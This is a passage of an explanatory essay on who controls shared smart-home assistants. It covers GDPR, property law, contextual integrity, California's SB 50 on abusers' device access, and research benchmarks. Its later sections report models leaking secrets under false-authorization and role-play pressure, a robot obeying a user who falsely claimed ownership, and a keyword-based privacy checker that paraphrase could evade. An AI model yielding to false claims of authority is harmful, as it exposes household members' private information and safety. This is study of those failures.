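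De Conca thinks courts could stretch the law this far but shouldn't. When Ana asks for a song while a guest is talking, processing the guest's voice serves no purpose of hers. The company designed that processing, and she has no influence over it. De Conca also cites a warning from Michal Bobek, an advocate general (an adviser to the court), that making everyone responsible means nobody is. A guest injured by a toaster with a manufacturing fault has no product liability claim against the host, and De Conca sees no reason to treat a speaker differently.

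This is convincing for guests but less so for people who live together, whom De Conca's analysis doesn't cover. Bobek's objection was partly practical, since a "controller" without access to the data can't give anyone a copy. But Ana can open the app, look through the log and delete entries, as De Conca's own account of these devices shows. She may therefore have a good deal of power over who in the house hears Ben's words, even if she has none over how Amazon processes them.

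It would make little difference if she were a controller, because the GDPR doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". De Conca expects this exemption to cover most uses of a smart speaker. It may not apply if Ana posts the recording on an open social media profile, uses it for business, or has a camera that films the street. The regulation mostly doesn't cover what she does in the kitchen, but it still applies to Amazon. De Conca notes that other laws, such as those on civil wrongs and crimes, still cover harm between individuals. So Dev can make a data protection claim against a company in another country but has little basis for one against his mother, the person he is worried about.

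### Residents who feel like owners

A rule based on ownership would also have to account for what people in shared homes mean by "ownership". For *Owning and Sharing*, Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea (2021) interviewed 19 people in the UK: four account holders, six people who lived with a smart speaker registered to someone else, and nine visitors. Participants said whether they considered themselves owners, drew what they thought happened when a speaker gave a weather forecast, played a song or turned on a light, and discussed their worries.

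Five of the six residents without the account called themselves owners. Most had neither bought the speaker nor set it up, and some named a father or a flatmate as the account holder. The sixth, whose partner had put a speaker in the living room without asking, explained the lack of control by saying "I didn't put it there". If Ana's family also saw themselves as owners, four people could qualify under a rule that the recording belongs to the owner.

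Residents could feel like owners of the speaker without knowing what an owner would know about it. One was surprised to realize during the interview that music requests played through the account holder's Spotify. Few participants mentioned that the speaker kept a history of requests, and they worried much more about companies than about the people they lived with. The visitors were warier in one respect, as four of them didn't want to use somebody else's speaker for anything personal, such as a health question, because the owner or a bystander would have a record of it.

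The sample was small and young, with an average age of about 26, and 15 of the 19 participants were students, so the proportions may be quite different in families like Ana's. The study is more useful for understanding people's reasoning than for estimating how common each view is. One account holder was startled when a flatmate's horror film started playing through the speaker in the account holder's bedroom. Both were embarrassed, and the account holder told the interviewer, "Even as friends and family, we do not share everything," a complaint that had very little to do with who owned the speaker.

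### The best case for property in data

Property still has an advantage over a promise. The Law Commission's *Digital Assets* (2025) explains that property rights can in principle be enforced against anyone, while a personal right binds only someone who has taken on a duty. Suppose Ben promises Dev never to share the recording and then sends it to his brother. The brother made no promise, but if the recording were Dev's property, Dev could claim it from him or from anyone the brother sent it to.

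The Commission adds that property rights matter in bankruptcy and on death. If the company behind the assistant failed, a family that owned its records would have a better argument for getting them back before creditors sold them. If Ana died, her records could pass to her children like her other belongings, without depending on the company's terms. Newman's view that a digital file is enough of a thing to own suggests that the law could provide these benefits without treating every fact about Dev as property.

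However, all of these gains apply against people outside the home. If Ana held a right she could enforce against everyone, she could also enforce it against Ben and Dev, so the law would have to decide who holds the right before anyone could use it. Making all three of them co-owners wouldn't avoid that choice. If each co-owner could use the recording freely, Ana could send it to the doctor with Ben's sentence included. If each had a veto, Dev could stop his parents from using it to get him medical help.

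### Judging a disclosure by its setting

In the 2000s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different approach called "contextual integrity". She argued that information always comes with expectations from the setting in which someone shared it, and that a disclosure is wrong when it breaks them. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her symptoms, but not to tell her employer. Whether a disclosure is wrong depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the sender got it, but not on who owns whatever it is stored in.

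This handles the three orders better than any of the ownership rules. Ana and Ben were talking as parents about getting Dev treated, so telling a doctor about the attacks fits the setting. Ben's depression came up in an argument with his partner, and passing it on without asking him doesn't fit that setting. The assistant could therefore send the doctor a short description of the attacks, after checking it with Dev, and leave out Ben's depression. Ben could mention the family history himself if he wanted to.

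Dev should learn what his mother is telling the doctor, because it is about his own health. He has a weaker claim to hear his parents arguing, since they didn't expect him to listen. Once the description exists, nobody has much need for the audio, so the assistant can delete it as Ben asked. It should first wait 30 days, as it does for other shared records, in case Ana objects. It should also remove Ben's remark from its notes.

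Repeating something to people who were there raises much less concern. If Ana has forgotten which clinic Ben suggested, the assistant can tell her, because she has already heard it.

The weakness of this approach is that the expectations in a setting are harder to establish than who bought a device. Participants in the study by Meng and colleagues agreed that visitors could ask for music or facts, but many found it difficult to say what else was acceptable. Ana may believe that parents of a 15-year-old share everything about his health, while Ben may have grown up in a family where nobody discussed such things. An assistant that has to infer these expectations can get them wrong, and someone who wants information disclosed can claim the request is medical. Custom can also be unfair, for instance if Ben has always read Ana's messages and she has never dared to object.

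Locks reduce how much the assistant has to guess. Anything behind a person's own PIN or profile could stay there unless that person releases it or there is an emergency. Unlocked records, such as the one from the kitchen, require harder judgments. Before sending any of these out of the house, the assistant could ask everyone whose private information is involved, and keep the record where it is until they answer.

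As the speaker's owner, Ana can still unplug it or replace it with one that stores nothing, but she shouldn't be able to insist on recording. De Conca quotes guidance from an EU advisory body on data protection, which said that people with connected devices should tell others about them and respect the wishes of anyone who doesn't want their data collected. This principle also supplies the reason missing from the earlier dispute over recording a family discussion. People talking in a kitchen expect that nobody is keeping their words, so the assistant should stop recording when Ben tells it to, unless someone needs the record for their own safety.

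## Who keeps control when a couple separates or one partner is abusive?

Suppose a family lives in California, and a judge has ordered Ana to move out because she has been violent toward Ben, who stays in the house with the children. Ana still owns the kitchen speaker and holds its account. From a hotel room, she can turn off the heating, unlock the front door and play back what the family said at dinner. A rule that favors the owner would support her, as would one that favors the account holder, and nobody could defend either result to Ben. Ana is the abuser in this example only because she holds the account. In the real cases below, the wife accuses the husband.

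The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 50 (Ashby)* (2025), an analysis written for California lawmakers, describes the same pattern. The abuser is often the named account holder, probably installed the devices, and still has access after the victim has escaped or even obtained a restraining order. The analysis quotes a newspaper interview with the head of a shelter in San Rafael, whose residents described thermostats jumping to 100 degrees and speakers blasting music. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 50 (Ashby)* (2025) reports that other women told shelters the code on the front-door lock changed every day, or the doorbell kept ringing when nobody was there, and that some of them thought they were going crazy.

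### Two companies that followed the title

A San Francisco couple bought a Tesla in 2016. The husband made himself the administrator of its account and listed his wife as an additional driver. After they separated in 2018, she reported finding the doors open and the charging turned off. Reuters' *An abused wife took on Tesla over tracking tech. She lost* describes how Tesla refused to end the husband's access, despite a restraining order against him, because he was still a co-owner on the title. He denied tracking her. She sued Tesla and lost in 2022, when Judge Curtis Karnow wrote that both spouses had a right to use the technology and that it was unclear how Tesla could tell whether her allegations were legitimate.

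Property law helped Christine Dowdall, in Louisiana, even less. Hill (2023) reports in the New York Times that the loan and title for her Mercedes were in her husband's name because he had the better credit score. Although Dowdall made the payments, had a restraining order against him, and had won sole use of the car during the divorce proceedings, Mercedes told her that her husband was the customer and would keep his access. She eventually paid a mechanic $400 to disable the tracking, which also disabled the navigation and the emergency button.

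Both companies relied on a fact that was easy to check. In the Tesla case, that fact didn't favor the husband, because the wife was also an owner. Tesla treated their co-ownership as a reason to leave things as they were. The default suggested earlier for co-owners who live together, that neither can remove the other, would have produced the same result. That default is reasonable only while both owners live in the home and neither is afraid of the other.

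### How California's SB 50 works

Since January 1, 2026, a victim in Ben's position has been able to go to the company directly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025) covers most devices that connect to the internet, which would include the kitchen speaker. It works like this:

1. Who may apply. Ben can apply as a "survivor" of domestic violence, a sexual offense, false imprisonment, human trafficking or certain other acts. So can someone who cares for a victim, or a representative whom the survivor chooses. Nobody needs to have been convicted.
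2. Proof of the abuse. Ben can send a restraining order, a police report or another official record. A signed affidavit from a licensed medical or mental health provider, a social worker or a victim services provider also counts.
3. Proof of possession. He must show his "exclusive legal possession or control" of the device. The law's examples include a divorce decree, a restraining order, or another document indicating that he alone has the use or control of it.
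4. Details. He identifies the device and the person he wants to cut off.
5. The response. Within two business days of receiving a complete request, the company must either end Ana's access and tell Ben, or explain how he can reset the device to remove all account holders.
6. The penalty. A company that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each device. So does Ana, if she goes on using access that the company has ended. If Ben brings the case himself and wins, he receives the penalty and can recover his legal costs.

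The company can't charge Ben a fee or refuse because the account is behind on its payments. It also can't require Ana's approval, so she no longer has a veto as the account holder.

The company also may not tell Ana that it has cut her off. An earlier draft was written on the assumption that she would get a formal notice, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed prohibiting that notice. In its analysis, the committee stressed that leaving is the most dangerous time for a victim. An assistant should normally message an absent co-owner before doing something that affects her, but here the message could get Ben hurt.

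The bill met little resistance, though some media and technology companies argued that the penalty should apply per request, since one security system may include several cameras, according to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 50 (Ashby)* (2025). The bill's author replied that the abuse happens at each device, and the penalty stayed the same.

### Ending access or explaining a reset

In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Judiciary described the reset as a fallback for cases where the company couldn't end the abuser's access. The final text lets the company choose between ending the access and offering the reset. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 50* (2025) notes that the Assembly's amendments loosened the companies' obligations, though it doesn't single out this change.

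A reset method counts only if it relies solely on the survivor being physically near the device and needs no PIN, password or other credential. Holding down a button on the speaker would qualify. This is close to a rule of simple possession, since anyone standing next to the speaker can take it over, whatever the receipt or account records show. If a device has no such method, the company presumably has to end Ana's access itself.

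A reset works well for a thermostat but poorly for an assistant. It removes Ana from the speaker, but her cloud account may still hold two years of conversations, including Ben's. SB 50 defines access to include remotely viewing data collected through a device, so a company that ends her access should also block the old recordings. If the company only explains how to reset the speaker, the recordings probably stay in her account. Ben would also lose the routines and reminders he relies on. Although the company can't notify Ana, her app may well show that the speaker has gone offline.

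Companies still have a reason to prefer the reset. If Amazon wrongly cuts Ana off, she may complain or sue, and SB 50 doesn't protect the company from liability. Amazon can reduce that risk by sending Ben instructions for a reset, because it then hasn't removed anyone itself. California could fix this by requiring companies to end access wherever they can, as the committee thought the bill did.

### What the court order contributes

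SB 50's possession test sounds like property law, but SB 50 lists restraining orders among the examples for both proofs, so one court order may be enough for the whole request. The judge who issues that order considers whether Ben needs protection, and largely not who paid for the speaker. The possession test then gives effect to the judge's decision about safety.

This is still a sensible use of property law. The company can check a document without judging the couple's quarrel, and Ana can dispute the order before the judge who issued it. The rule meets all three conditions for success, as long as the order is clear.

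A restraining order may not settle who controls the speaker. It might tell Ana to stay away from Ben and the house without mentioning the device. A company could read the law as accepting any restraining order, or only one that gives Ben the device. Advocates quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee advise people to ask the judge to include all smart-home accounts, known and unknown, in the order. Ben should do that at the first hearing.

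SB 50 also makes such an order easier to get. California judges can prohibit someone from "disturbing the peace" of a partner, and the law now states that this includes conduct through connected devices. People had worried that changing the temperature in someone's house might not violate a no-contact order. If Ana turns off the heating from her hotel, Ben can now cite that as grounds for an order, then use the order to end her remote access.

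### Victims the law leaves out

Ben gets much less help if Ana still lives with him. He may have a police report and a doctor's affidavit, but he can't show exclusive possession of a speaker they both use every day. If he resets it by hand, she will notice and can set it up again the same evening. He would first need a court to order her out of the home or give him the device, so a victim who isn't ready to go to court can't use the law.

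The possession test also does little for a victim who flees. If Ben takes the children to his brother's and leaves the speaker behind, Ana has possession of it, even though it contains his conversations. He can't pass the test without a court order for a device he may not want back.

SB 50's definitions leave some gaps. The law doesn't cover devices that are more than ten years old or that the company no longer supports. It also exempts any entity subject to the federal law on shared phone plans. Read literally, this could exempt a phone company even for the smart-home devices it sells.

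### False claims

Judge Karnow worried that "a jilted partner might fabricate misuse charges" to punish the other. The proof of abuse that SB 50 requires wouldn't stop a determined liar, because a police officer's written report that someone has made a complaint is enough, even if nobody has investigated it. A judge can also issue a restraining order based solely on the affidavit or testimony of the person asking for it.

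Requiring proof of possession screens out more of these claims. If Ben invents a complaint while he and Ana live together, he still has no document giving him exclusive possession. To get one from a court, he would have to swear a false affidavit, which is perjury. But if he gets the order, Ana may learn of his request to the company only when her app stops working. SB 50 gives her no way to contest the request with the company, so she would have to challenge the order in court.

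Wrongly refusing Ben is worse than wrongly cutting Ana off. If the company wrongly cuts Ana off, she loses remote control of devices in a house where, according to the documents, she has no right to them, and the company can restore her access later. If it wrongly refuses Ben, someone who has hurt him can go on listening to him and unlocking his door. A fairly low standard of proof therefore seems right. With that standard, ending Ana's access is better than resetting the devices, because a reset may erase settings that nobody can restore.

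Two business days is a long time for somebody in danger. If Ben's request arrives on a Friday, the company has until Tuesday. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1394*, an analysis of the 2024 bill on connected cars, raised the same concern about survivors who need to escape. An assistant could suspend Ana's remote use of the locks, cameras and microphone as soon as the request arrived, and restore it if the documents proved inadequate. If the claim were false, she would lose remote control for a couple of days, which seems acceptable.

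### Amazon's procedure and the first year

Amazon's *California Device Protection Request* tells survivors to start with the contact option on its device support page. They must provide the two proofs and identify the devices and the person whose access they want to end. Amazon accepts essentially the documents that the law lists, and promises either to end that access or to explain how to reset the device. It doesn't tell applicants which to expect, though this could determine whether Ana keeps the old recordings.

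As of December 2026, there seem to be no public reports of lawsuits or penalties under SB 50, and no public figures on how many people have applied. This could mean that companies are complying, or that few victims know about the law. Before the law took effect, Local News Matters reported that Google's Nest and Amazon's Ring and Blink hadn't responded to questions about it. Casey Gwinn, who founded one of the groups that sponsored the bill, warned that agencies had no paid staff to help survivors apply. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported that California's Department of Justice expected to need one new analyst to help them, at about $167,000 a year.

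### Cars and phone lines

California amended its separate rule for connected cars in June 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 719* (2026) requires no proof of abuse. The applicant provides the vehicle identification number and proof of legal possession, which can be the title or a court order awarding the car. If the title shows joint ownership, a court order awarding one person sole possession or exclusive use takes priority over it. Under this rule, Tesla could no longer refuse a wife with such an order because her husband is on the title.

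The rule covers only vehicles with a gross weight rating under 6,001 pounds. *SB 719 (Cabaldon)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) explains this limit as a way to exempt commercial vehicles, but the limit probably also excludes some large family SUVs. Because title alone is enough to invoke the rule, an abuser who is the sole owner could use it to cut off the victim. The priority for court orders mentions only joint titles, so it doesn't clearly settle a case like Dowdall's, where she has the court order but he holds the title.

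The U.S. Congress' *Safe Connections Act of 2022* (2022) lets an adult survivor leave a phone plan shared with an abuser, or have the abuser's line removed from it. The survivor must provide proof of the abuse, but to take out their own line they only have to state that they use it, not prove possession. The Act also protects phone companies from liability for complying.

| | Home devices | Cars | Phone lines |
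|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | California | California | United States |
| Proof of abuse | Yes | No | Yes |
| Connection to the thing | Exclusive legal possession or control | Title or a court order | Using the line |
| What the company does within two business days | Ends access or explains a reset | Ends access | Separates the line |
| Account holder's approval | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

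The phone rule can rely on use because each line normally has one user. Five people use the kitchen speaker, so use alone can't determine who should keep it. But an assistant company could copy the phone rule's idea of separation by moving Ben's profile, history and reminders to his own account, without taking away any of Ana's access. Ben wouldn't need exclusive possession for this, so it would help even while they live together. It would protect his past conversations, but not anything the speaker picks up later.

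### A pet or a sofa?

None of these laws divides the assistant's memory when a couple separates. If Ana and Ben part peacefully, SB 50 doesn't apply, and they have to sort out the devices themselves. Control of the heating, locks and cameras should go to whoever stays in the house, because they affect the people living there. Ana can collect her speaker like her other belongings. The assistant could ask both of them to confirm the moving date and end her remote access on that date. If she says she hasn't moved out, it shouldn't remove her just because Ben says she has.

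The assistant's memory is harder to divide, and the law on pets offers a comparison. Section 6320 of California's Family Code, which SB 50 amended, lets a judge include in a protective order the "exclusive care, possession, or control" of an animal that either partner owns. Ben could therefore keep Ana's dog without becoming its owner. SB 50 uses nearly the same words for devices, so a judge's order could also give one partner control of the speaker without changing who owns it.

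The reasons for treating a dog differently from a sofa apply only partly to an assistant. If Ana takes the sofa, Ben can buy another with his share of the money. Money can't replace a particular dog, and the dog can't be in two homes at once. It can also suffer, and the same section lets the judge order Ana to stay away from it and not harm it. With an assistant, the danger is that Ana will use it to harm Ben, so the order needs to restrict the commands she can give it.

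Family memory is hard to replace, like the dog. A new speaker costs $40, but it won't have the records of Mia's allergies or where her bedtime story stopped. Unlike a dog, the memory can be in both homes. The company could sell the couple a second speaker and copy the shared records to it, so that Mia's story could continue in either home. The couple could then treat the original speaker as ordinary household property and share the memory.

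Separating parents can each keep a copy of the information they both already knew, but each copy should leave out anything the other person said privately or kept behind a PIN. After abuse, even shared records can be dangerous, since they may show which clinic Ben uses or which relatives he would stay with. Once a company has cut off Ana's access, SB 50 prohibits it from giving her data about Ben. She could still receive her own private conversations, and information about Mia's allergies if she is going to cook for her.

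## Can an assistant apply these rules reliably?

To give Ana her own conversations after a separation and withhold Ben's, the assistant has to know who said what. Most of the rules so far depend on facts of this kind. The assistant often has to establish them in a second or two, while someone waits for an answer, whereas a Texas court spent two days on one confiscated phone.

### Four steps for one order

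Suppose Ana and Ben are still together, and at nine in the evening a voice in the kitchen says, "Unlock the front door." To apply a property rule, the assistant has to do four things:

1. Identify the speaker. The voice could be Ben's, Dev's imitation of Ben, or a recording. If someone has turned voice recognition off, the assistant may have nothing to go on.
2. Establish the speaker's property relation. Ben may be a co-owner of the assistant or only a user of Ana's. Receipts and account records go out of date, and people lie.
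3. Find the rule for this kind of command. The assistant has to decide whether unlocking the door counts as everyday use or as dealing with an outsider.
4. Carry out the order or refuse it. An assistant that got everything else right can still give in when Dev argues with it for long enough.

Later steps usually don't correct an earlier mistake. If the assistant mistakes Dev for Ben, it can look up Ben's standing correctly, choose the correct rule, and still open the door for the wrong person. Researchers have mostly tested the second and fourth steps, usually by supplying the answers to the others.

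### A robot that learned what belonged to whom

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built an early system for the second step and ran it on Baxter, a two-armed robot. For each object, the system stores the probability that each person owns it. These probabilities don't have to add up to one, because two people can own the same thing. If both claim it, the system records them as joint owners.

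The system combines these probabilities with rules about what the robot may do. Suppose it tracks only one person, Alexis, and puts the chance that a wallet belongs to Alexis at 75%. A rule against throwing away owned objects applies to the wallet with a value of 0.75. When someone tells the robot to clear the table, the robot won't throw away the wallet if 0.75 is above a threshold the user has set. If the threshold is 0.8, the robot throws the wallet away even though it probably belongs to Alexis.

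People can state such rules directly, or the system can learn them from examples. Each time someone forbids or allows an action on a particular object, it looks for a rule that covers the forbidden cases and leaves out the allowed ones. It can also work backwards from an objection to an owner, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{owned} \mid \text{forbidden}) = \frac{P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{owned}) \, P(\text{owned})}{P(\text{forbidden})}$$

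If the rule about owned objects is the only one against throwing things away, then $P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{owned})$ is 1 and $P(\text{forbidden})$ is 0.75. A single "Don't throw that away" therefore raises the probability that Alexis owns the wallet from 75% to 100%. But if the wallet is red and another rule forbids throwing away anything red, $P(\text{forbidden})$ is already 1. The robot then learns nothing about the owner from the objection, and the probability stays at 75%.

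Tan and colleagues tested the system's learning in a simulation with 20 colored blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and nobody owned the other five. The system had to discover three rules, such as not picking up anything that belonged to one particular person. The table shows how often the rules it learned gave the right answer about what it was allowed to do.

| | Permissions for all blocks | For half | For a quarter |
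|---|---|---|---|
| Owners known for certain | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| Owners uncertain | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed it was allowed to do anything would have been right 58.3% of the time. In another test, the system was given the owners of half the blocks and predicted the owners of the rest with about 90% accuracy, using each block's position and color and how recently each person had handled it. The simulation placed each person's blocks close together, which made prediction easier than it would be on Ana's kitchen counter.

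The demonstration on the real robot is more worrying for a household. One user stopped the robot from throwing away an object by saying, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot later refused a second user's order to throw the same object away, but obeyed after the second user claimed to be its only owner. That is acceptable in a laboratory, where nobody is lying, but in Ana's kitchen Ben could win any argument over the speaker by falsely claiming to own it.

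Even with honest users, this robot learned whose objects to leave alone but not whose orders to follow. In Hohfeld's terms, it learned about people's claims but not their powers. It took orders from whoever was speaking and refused only when a rule protected the object. Such a robot could learn not to throw away Ana's speaker, but it would have no way to choose between Ben's news and Mia's story. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that it couldn't represent borrowing or settle conflicts between norms, so it couldn't have accounted for Ruth's role.

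### Guessing owners from what people do

Newer systems are better at telling an owner from a user. Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Is This?*, point out that a child using a computer may only have borrowed it. Their system gives a language model the family members' roles and occupations and a history of who has used each object. It then applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a larger set of plausible answers when the evidence is weaker. If the set of possible owners is too large, the robot asks somebody. In a simulated home, the system identified exactly the right owner or owners 98.8% of the time.

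Huber, Hammele and Pirk (*COOL*, 2026) had a robot watch an office and label each object as owned by someone, shared, or unknown. The system treats drinking from a mug as stronger evidence of ownership than standing next to it. On a synthetic record of one office day, it answered every ownership question correctly, while the simpler methods tested scored between 0% and 33%.

These results are impressive for mugs and backpacks but less useful for the kitchen speaker, because five people use it and their use reveals little about who owns it. A robot that judged by behavior would probably label the speaker "shared". If Ben were at home all day, the robot might label most of the kitchen as his. Family roles are good evidence about who owns a school bag, but they don't help much with the speaker, because guessing its owner from who is the father and who is the mother would mean relying on a stereotype.

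It would be more useful for an assistant to ask when it isn't sure. Ana and Ben could tell it who owns the speaker, who has borrowed it, and until when, and it could record only what both of them confirm. If they disagree, the assistant at least learns that ownership is in dispute. It would have to ask again now and then, since a gift or a separation can change the answer.

### Finding the rule for an order

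Once people have entered their roles, an ordinary computer program can do much of the third step. In *KRATOS*, Sikder, Babun and colleagues (2019) built one for smart homes. It ranks owners highest, followed by other adults, guests and children. If two people want conflicting settings, the program applies the higher-ranked person's choice.

When people of equal rank disagree, the program proposes a compromise. If one wants the house at 60 to 70 degrees and the other at 65 to 75, it chooses 65 to 70. If they want 60 to 70 and 75 to 80, it proposes 67 to 75, roughly the average. If they reject that, it refers the dispute to someone of higher rank or to an administrator. Sikder and colleagues collected settings from 43 smart-home users and report that the program handled every conflict among those settings. But Ana and Ben would both be owners, so if they rejected the compromise, nobody of higher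 rank could settle the dispute.

The program's task was also easier than a conversational assistant's, because its users chose a device and entered a range of times or values. Suppose Dev says, "Get the house ready for Ruth." That could mean turning up the heating, buying milk, giving Ruth access to the assistant, and telling her about Mia's allergies. These actions fall under four of the five kinds of command. If the assistant applies the heating rule to the whole request, Dev will have added a user without anyone noticing. The assistant should split the request into separate actions and find the rule for each. It can then turn up the heating and check the rest with a parent.

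### Following a ranking when people disagree

Yang and colleagues tested the fourth step with Muses-Bench, a set of simulated workplace scenarios they published in April 2026. The current, revised version covers 26 language models. To state its rule of precedence, let $r_i$ and $r_j$ be requests from two people with authority levels $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$. If the requests conflict and $\alpha_i > \alpha_j$, the model must carry out $r_i$, and it may not satisfy $r_j$ at the expense of $r_i$. If the requests are compatible, it should carry out both.

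The benchmark has three tasks:

- Instruction following. Up to ten people make requests. The model has to choose which ones to accept and, in a separate test, write responses that meet the requirements of the requests that take priority.
- Access control. The model guards something confidential, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Others try to get it by claiming false authorization, applying pressure or playing a role.
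- Meeting coordination. The model has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend, although some people reveal when they are free only if it asks.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorized people | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
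| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

Scores are out of 100. These four models had the highest averages of the 26, and the lowest, Llama 3 8B, averaged 41.8. GPT-5.6-Sol kept nearly every secret, but about four times in ten it failed to give information to someone entitled to it. An assistant like that would protect Dev's conversations well but would often refuse to read them to Dev.

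The models were less accurate when people's requests conflicted. GPT-5.6-Sol met 94.2% of the requirements when requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. The disagreement may not explain the whole drop. Yang and colleagues reran the conflict cases on four other models, giving them only the top-ranked person's request in each case. Qwen3-30B improved by 11 points and GPT-4o-mini by about 6, but GPT-5.2 hardly changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 7 points worse. For those last two, rival requests don't seem to have caused the mistakes. The requests in the conflict cases may have been harder to carry out.

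Privacy scores also fell as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 for keeping secrets in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth. A 15-year-old who wants to hear what his parents said about him can easily keep trying for ten rounds, so the later score is the better guide for a home.

The presence of other people also affects how well a model protects privacy, though not in a consistent direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell three times as far when other people took part in the conversation as when it was alone with the attacker. GPT-5.2 leaked something in 32% of its conversations alone with an attacker, but in none when others were present. A household assistant has to handle both kinds of conversation.

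In one of their smaller experiments, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and told the models that authority followed ownership of the task, not the title. Three of the four models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points. A home assistant that similarly favored status over ownership could take Ana's side about the music on Dev's own speaker just because she is the adult.

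None of this tests the first two steps, because every message carries its sender's name and the model receives each person's authority level or a list of who may see what. The 26 models also don't include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. These may do better, but newer models haven't always improved at this. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 for choosing requests, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 96.9.

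### Tests set in homes

The evidence from homes is thinner. *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025) describes a trial in which four members of a family gave one assistant conflicting requests at midnight. A child wanted something playful and noisy, another person wanted to celebrate, a third wanted quiet, and an older relative wanted the lights, music and television off. The paper reports that the assistant resolved such conflicts in less than a minute, while a rival system with a separate agent for each person mostly failed. These results are little more than anecdotal because they come from one family's requests on one evening.

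*ROBOT VALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses a much larger sample of 8,707 synthetic household scenes. Each scene offers a robot several actions that serve different values. In one, a woman is crying against the wall and the floor is wet, so the robot can comfort her or mop. The scenes test whether an instruction about priorities changes what a model chooses, although the conflicts are between values and not between two people's orders.

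The study tested ten fairly small models that robotics researchers use, and they often failed to follow the instructions they were given. When the instruction favored the kind of action a model already preferred, the model chose correctly 65% to 80% of the time. When the instruction went against its preference, it was right only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for picking at random. "Follow the owner's commands" was one of the values tested, though it accounted for under 4% of the actions. A manufacturer that told such a model to put the owner first might see little effect if the model tended to accommodate the person in front of it. Training helped a good deal. One model's accuracy on instructions that opposed its preferences rose from 18% to 78%.

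### Keeping the permissions outside the model

One possible remedy is to write the household's rules into the model's instructions. Yang and colleagues tried this by listing everyone's identity, role and authority, and adding a procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B's score rose by 7.3 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 5.8.

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, moved the rules out of the model altogether. Their system surrounds it with four components:

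1. A gatekeeper records what each person may see before the model produces anything.
2. A mediator plans how to treat each person's request, without changing the permissions or the ranking.
3. A separate worker, which is another call to the model, answers each person without seeing the other people's conversations.
4. A checker, which is ordinary code, searches each reply for protected information and replaces the reply with a refusal if it would reach the wrong person.

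Fan and colleagues tested this with four models on two Muses-Bench tasks. All four got a perfect privacy score. They also became more helpful to people with permission. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score for serving these people rose from 59.7% to 98.9%. When instructions conflicted, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 87.0% to 97.4%, and that of the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano rose from 30.9% to 78.1%.

The perfect privacy score is less impressive than it looks because the checker searches for the same protected words that the test counts as leaks. That works for a door code, but it would probably miss a sentence telling Ruth that Ben "had a hard time at college", because a list of protected words is unlikely to contain that phrase. The system also receives the correct permissions as an input. Fan and colleagues note that real organizations would have ambiguous delegation and informal authority, and families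 would have plenty of both.

Still, this is the right division of labor for property rules. The language model can interpret Dev's request, while a short program looks up whether he may have what he asks for. Dev can't change the result by claiming to co-own the speaker. But the program will enforce a wrong entry as strictly as a right one, so Ana and Ben need a way to see and dispute the entries.

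### How sure the assistant has to be

The assistant will often be fairly sure, but not certain, that the speaker has authority. How sure it needs to be should depend on what happens if it is wrong. Let $p$ be its confidence that the speaker has command authority for this order. Let $B$ be the benefit of obeying someone who has that authority, and $H$ the harm of obeying someone who doesn't. If refusing counts as zero, the assistant should act when

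$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

The numbers in the table are only illustrative.

| Order | Benefit | Harm | Confidence needed | At $p = 0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play music | 1 | 1 | Above 0.50 | Obey |
| Unlock the front door | 1 | 50 | Above 0.98 | Don't obey |
| Unlock it for someone stuck outside in the snow | 20 | 50 | Above 0.71 | Obey |

At the same level of confidence, the assistant plays music but doesn't unlock the door. The third row shows why a fixed threshold like the one on Tan and colleagues' robot isn't enough. Refusing someone in the snow does real damage, so the benefit of obeying has to include the damage it prevents.

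The confidence required for the door is harder to reach than it seems, because $p$ depends on the first three steps all being right. If each is right 96.5% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right about 90% of the time. Even at 99% each, all three are right only about 97% of the time, which isn't enough for the door. These estimates are somewhat low, since mistaking Ana for Ben does no harm if both may open it.

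The assistant can also ask before acting. Suppose a question always gets a true answer but causes annoyance that subtracts 0.2 from the value of the outcome. At $p = 0.90$, playing the music immediately is worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ on average, while asking first is worth $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, so the assistant should just play the music. Opening the door immediately is worth $0.9 - 5 = -4.1$, refusing is worth 0, and asking first is worth 0.7, so the assistant should ask.

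Whoever chooses these numbers has some control over whom the assistant obeys. If Ana could set the harm of obeying Ben at 1,000, she could effectively remove him as a user. The company could set a value for each kind of command and let the family change it only if both adults agree.

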